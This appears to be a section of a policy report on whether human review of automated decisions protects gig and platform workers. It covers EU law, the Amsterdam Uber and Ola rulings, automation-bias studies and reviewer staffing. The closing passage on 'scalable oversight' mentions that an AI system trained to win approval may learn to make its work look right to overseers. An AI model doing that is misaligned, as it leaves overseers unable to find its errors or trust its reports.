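| International governance of platforms | The Convention as a whole | Duties for clients; cross-border inspection |
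| Humans take the final decisions | Review on request, with "appropriate human involvement" (Art. 15) | A human decision, before or after the event |
| Cover work outside platforms (all but the platform proposal) | None | Binding ILO rules on algorithmic management for other workers |

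## Does a human final decision protect workers?

The EU has gone further than the ILO in turning the idea into legal duties. Three of its laws require a human role in automated decisions, but only one reserves certain decisions for a human.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious, such as dismissal. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. So a human is involved either before the decision, which takes it outside Article 22, or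 afterwards if the person asks. The article doesn't specify what this human must be able to do. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the human should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The word "solely" leaves open the loophole of a quick human sign-off, as the ILO's 1997 code does. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a courier's fraud score of 93 might be the decision even if an employee clicked the button. But SCHUFA sold its scores to banks, and a platform that uses its own score could argue that its case is different.

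Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI to build it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk AI includes systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal and evaluating performance. Under Article 26, an employer that uses such a system must have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a human to make the decision, so the software may act first as long as somebody can step in. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

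The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, comes closest to the Global Commission's sentence. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". This rule also covers self-employed workers. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and it has two weeks to answer a request for review.

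Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems. These overseers need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. The directive sets these conditions for the people who oversee and evaluate the systems, but Article 10(5) requires only "a human being". A platform might therefore argue that the clerk who closes accounts needs no special authority. A court would probably read the two rules together, but the text does not guarantee it.

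Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*, an article for the law firm Littler. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company.

| | Who must act | When | Power to overrule | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 22 | The company using the data | Before the decision, or on request afterwards | Not in the article; guidelines ask for authority to change the decision | Since May 2018 |
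| AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26 | The developer, then the employer | In the design, then during use | To disregard, reverse or stop | From 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive, Art. 10 | A human being, for the platform | Before an account is restricted, suspended or closed | Overseers can override automated decisions | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

The directive would allow the software to flag the courier's account on Friday evening, after the phone lost its signal under a bridge, but not to suspend it. Convention No. 193 only offers a review after the suspension.

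### How a court recognized a formality

Four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. They argued that the decisions were solely automated. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept it for three of the four drivers. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

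The appeal judges looked at what the reviewers knew and could do, and expected the company to prove it. A log showing that an employee opened the file and clicked "confirm" would not be enough. This standard is much more demanding than the Global Commission's sentence.

In related cases, six Uber drivers and a group of drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, had asked for their data and for an explanation of how the systems affected their work. The same court largely agreed with them and ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Ola's disclosure had to include how it used scores for the probability of fraud. Workers need this kind of information to show that a review was a formality, because otherwise only the company has the evidence.

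Both routes could narrow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would let companies resist data requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute, and call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposals to four past cases, including those of the Uber and Ola drivers. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. This is a thought experiment by a union-linked institute, but the legal reasoning is plausible.

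The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have softened some of this. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a first compromise text that seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right to human intervention and would let a company refuse a data request as abusive only if it can demonstrate the abuse. Yet its preamble still appears to accept automated decisions that a human could have made. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament also has a position. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form in early December 2026.

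### Why a reviewer may change nothing

Even if a company meets the Amsterdam court's standard, with an informed reviewer who is free to say no, the reviewer may agree with the machine almost every time. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It affects experts as well as beginners. Once people have an answer in front of them, they look less hard for contrary evidence and discount any they find.

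Kyra Wilson and three colleagues tested how AI advice affects hiring decisions in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. The main candidates were equally qualified, but names and memberships on their CVs suggested their race. Participants who had no AI advice, or neutral advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. Those whose AI favoured one race chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time. Participants who thought little of the AI's advice were still sometimes influenced by it. The applicants were invented, and a professional recruiter with a real vacancy might take more care. But these participants were free to disagree with the AI without penalty.

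The usual reply is to train overseers, and the AI Act requires that they can remain aware of automation bias. Wilson and colleagues found some support for training, as participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. This gain is useful but far too small to cancel out the effect of a biased system.

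Managers would not necessarily make better decisions if they overruled software more often. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a computerized job test. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation got workers who left sooner. This shows that managers who overrule software are often mistaken, but it does not show that the test was fair, because length of service matters more to the employer than to a rejected applicant.

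Ben Green had already described these problems in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Some banned solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that a superficial human role is enough to satisfy the bans, that officials with discretion often overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases, and that the usual ways of making human input meaningful, such as explanations and training, have not reliably worked. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

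Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before the agency goes ahead. Green was writing about governments, and employers don't answer to voters. Still, Green's remedy is close to the EESC's broad version of human-in-command, while Green's criticism applies to the Global Commission's narrower version.

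### Two reviewers, a thousand accounts

A hypothetical platform flags 1,000 accounts for fraud each day and employs two reviewers, who each work eight hours. Together they have 960 minutes, or just under 58 seconds per case if they take no breaks. In that time a reviewer can read the fraud score and perhaps the reason for it, but can't call the courier or find out that a jump in the courier's recorded location happened under a railway bridge.

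Suppose 950 of the 1,000 flags are correct. A reviewer who approves them all would be right 95% of the time, but 50 honest couriers would still lose their accounts that day. Reviewers also learn to trust the software because it is usually right.

Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 reviewers. The platform could also raise the score that triggers a flag until it flags only 100 accounts a day. The same two people would then have nearly ten minutes for each, but the platform would miss some fraud. The quality of the review therefore depends largely on decisions about staffing and thresholds that are made well before a reviewer opens the file.

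The best reply from defenders of human oversight is that a badly staffed review is an argument for rules about staffing. The Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources", though it gives no number. Platforms must assess the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. They must also consult the representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to advise the workers' side. These rules give a union a chance to bargain over the limit of 90 before anyone loses an account because of it, as De Stefano wanted. But consultation is weaker than bargaining, since the platform can listen and then do what it had planned.

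### Who takes the blame

Human reviewers can also end up protecting the company. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers answer for decisions that software effectively controls. The study interviewed 16 American workers. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five either had their work directed by software or made management decisions with it. The bankers had to explain loan refusals that they had not made and often could not understand. Two described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or natural disasters, and said the system gave bankers little opportunity to add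 that context.

A recruiting director in the study had the formal power to disagree with the AI. But its recommendation was the starting point, and "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Following the recommendation required hardly any explanation. The doctors were in a different position because checking and overruling the software was a normal part of their profession, and one radiologist described the human as "still the gold standard". The study had only 16 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and flyers, so it can't show how common these experiences are. It suggests, however, that formal authority matters less than whether a workplace treats disagreement as normal.

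A company could encourage this by requiring reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for overruling it. Reviewers could then no longer agree without explaining why, and a courier would have specific reasons to appeal against. Appeals also matter because the worker often knows a relevant fact missing from the data. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that keeping a human in the loop must be combined with ways for employees to challenge the data and put them in context. The employer's legal liability, on which De Stefano insisted, at least gives the company a financial reason to find out whether its reviews work.

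### What workers want from a human

Workers seem to want human contact for more than the final decision. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026), one of whom used to work for an Indian gig platform, interviewed 16 gig workers in India and 21 other people involved in the industry. The workers used chat support more than any other feature of their apps but found it poor at handling penalties, missing pay and closed accounts. They thought it unfair when a chatbot was the only way to complain, and wanted to reach a human within a fixed time. Many already believed that people behind the app controlled the rules, so having a human decision-maker did not in itself reassure them. They wanted to talk to someone who could fix the problem.

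Workers under algorithmic management in the American study had similar complaints. A crew member at a chain missed the contact with managers and colleagues that scheduling software had replaced. The same worker wondered why one colleague was "always, always at the bar", and whether speed was really the reason. Having a human approve each shift would not answer that question. The Platform Work Directive's rules on disclosure and data sharing may help platform workers more here than its rule on human decisions. Platforms must disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how much each one counts, and workers can have their data sent directly to someone else, such as a union.

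People do not always prefer a human manager. Min Kyung Lee, one of the researchers behind the American study, had tested this in an online experiment published in 2018. Participants read about management decisions attributed to either a person or an algorithm. They considered the two equally fair for assigning and scheduling work, but trusted the algorithm less and found it less fair for hiring and evaluating people. These were reactions to short descriptions, and someone who has worked under scheduling software for a year may feel differently. Still, the results support reserving human decisions for the more serious matters.

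### Human control outside the workplace

The same argument continues over weapons, where much more is at stake. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal weapons that operate without human control. Like the Global Commission, supporters of such a ban want a person to remain responsible for grave decisions. They face the same difficulty, because an officer with 20 seconds to approve a target is in much the same position as the fraud reviewer. But the Commission was writing about work, and its report does not cover the laws of war or an enemy who gains by acting faster.

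AI safety researchers also worry that people may be unable to check what advanced systems do, even if they have the authority and try hard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls part of this problem "scalable oversight". People can evaluate only a small share of what a fast system does, so it also has to behave well in the cases they don't evaluate. Oversight is harder when the system knows more than its overseer. With enough time and a map, a fraud reviewer can discover that the software was wrong about the bridge. But someone judging a long piece of work by a system more expert than they are might not find the mistake in a week, and a system trained to win approval may learn to make its work look right. Researchers are trying to use other AI systems to help with the checking, but those systems need to be checked too.

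The Commission's principle partly addresses this problem, because it keeps people responsible for decisions and does not let employers blame the algorithm. But the Commission wrote it for employers who could understand and correct their software if they tried. It does not cover systems that nobody in the company can judge.
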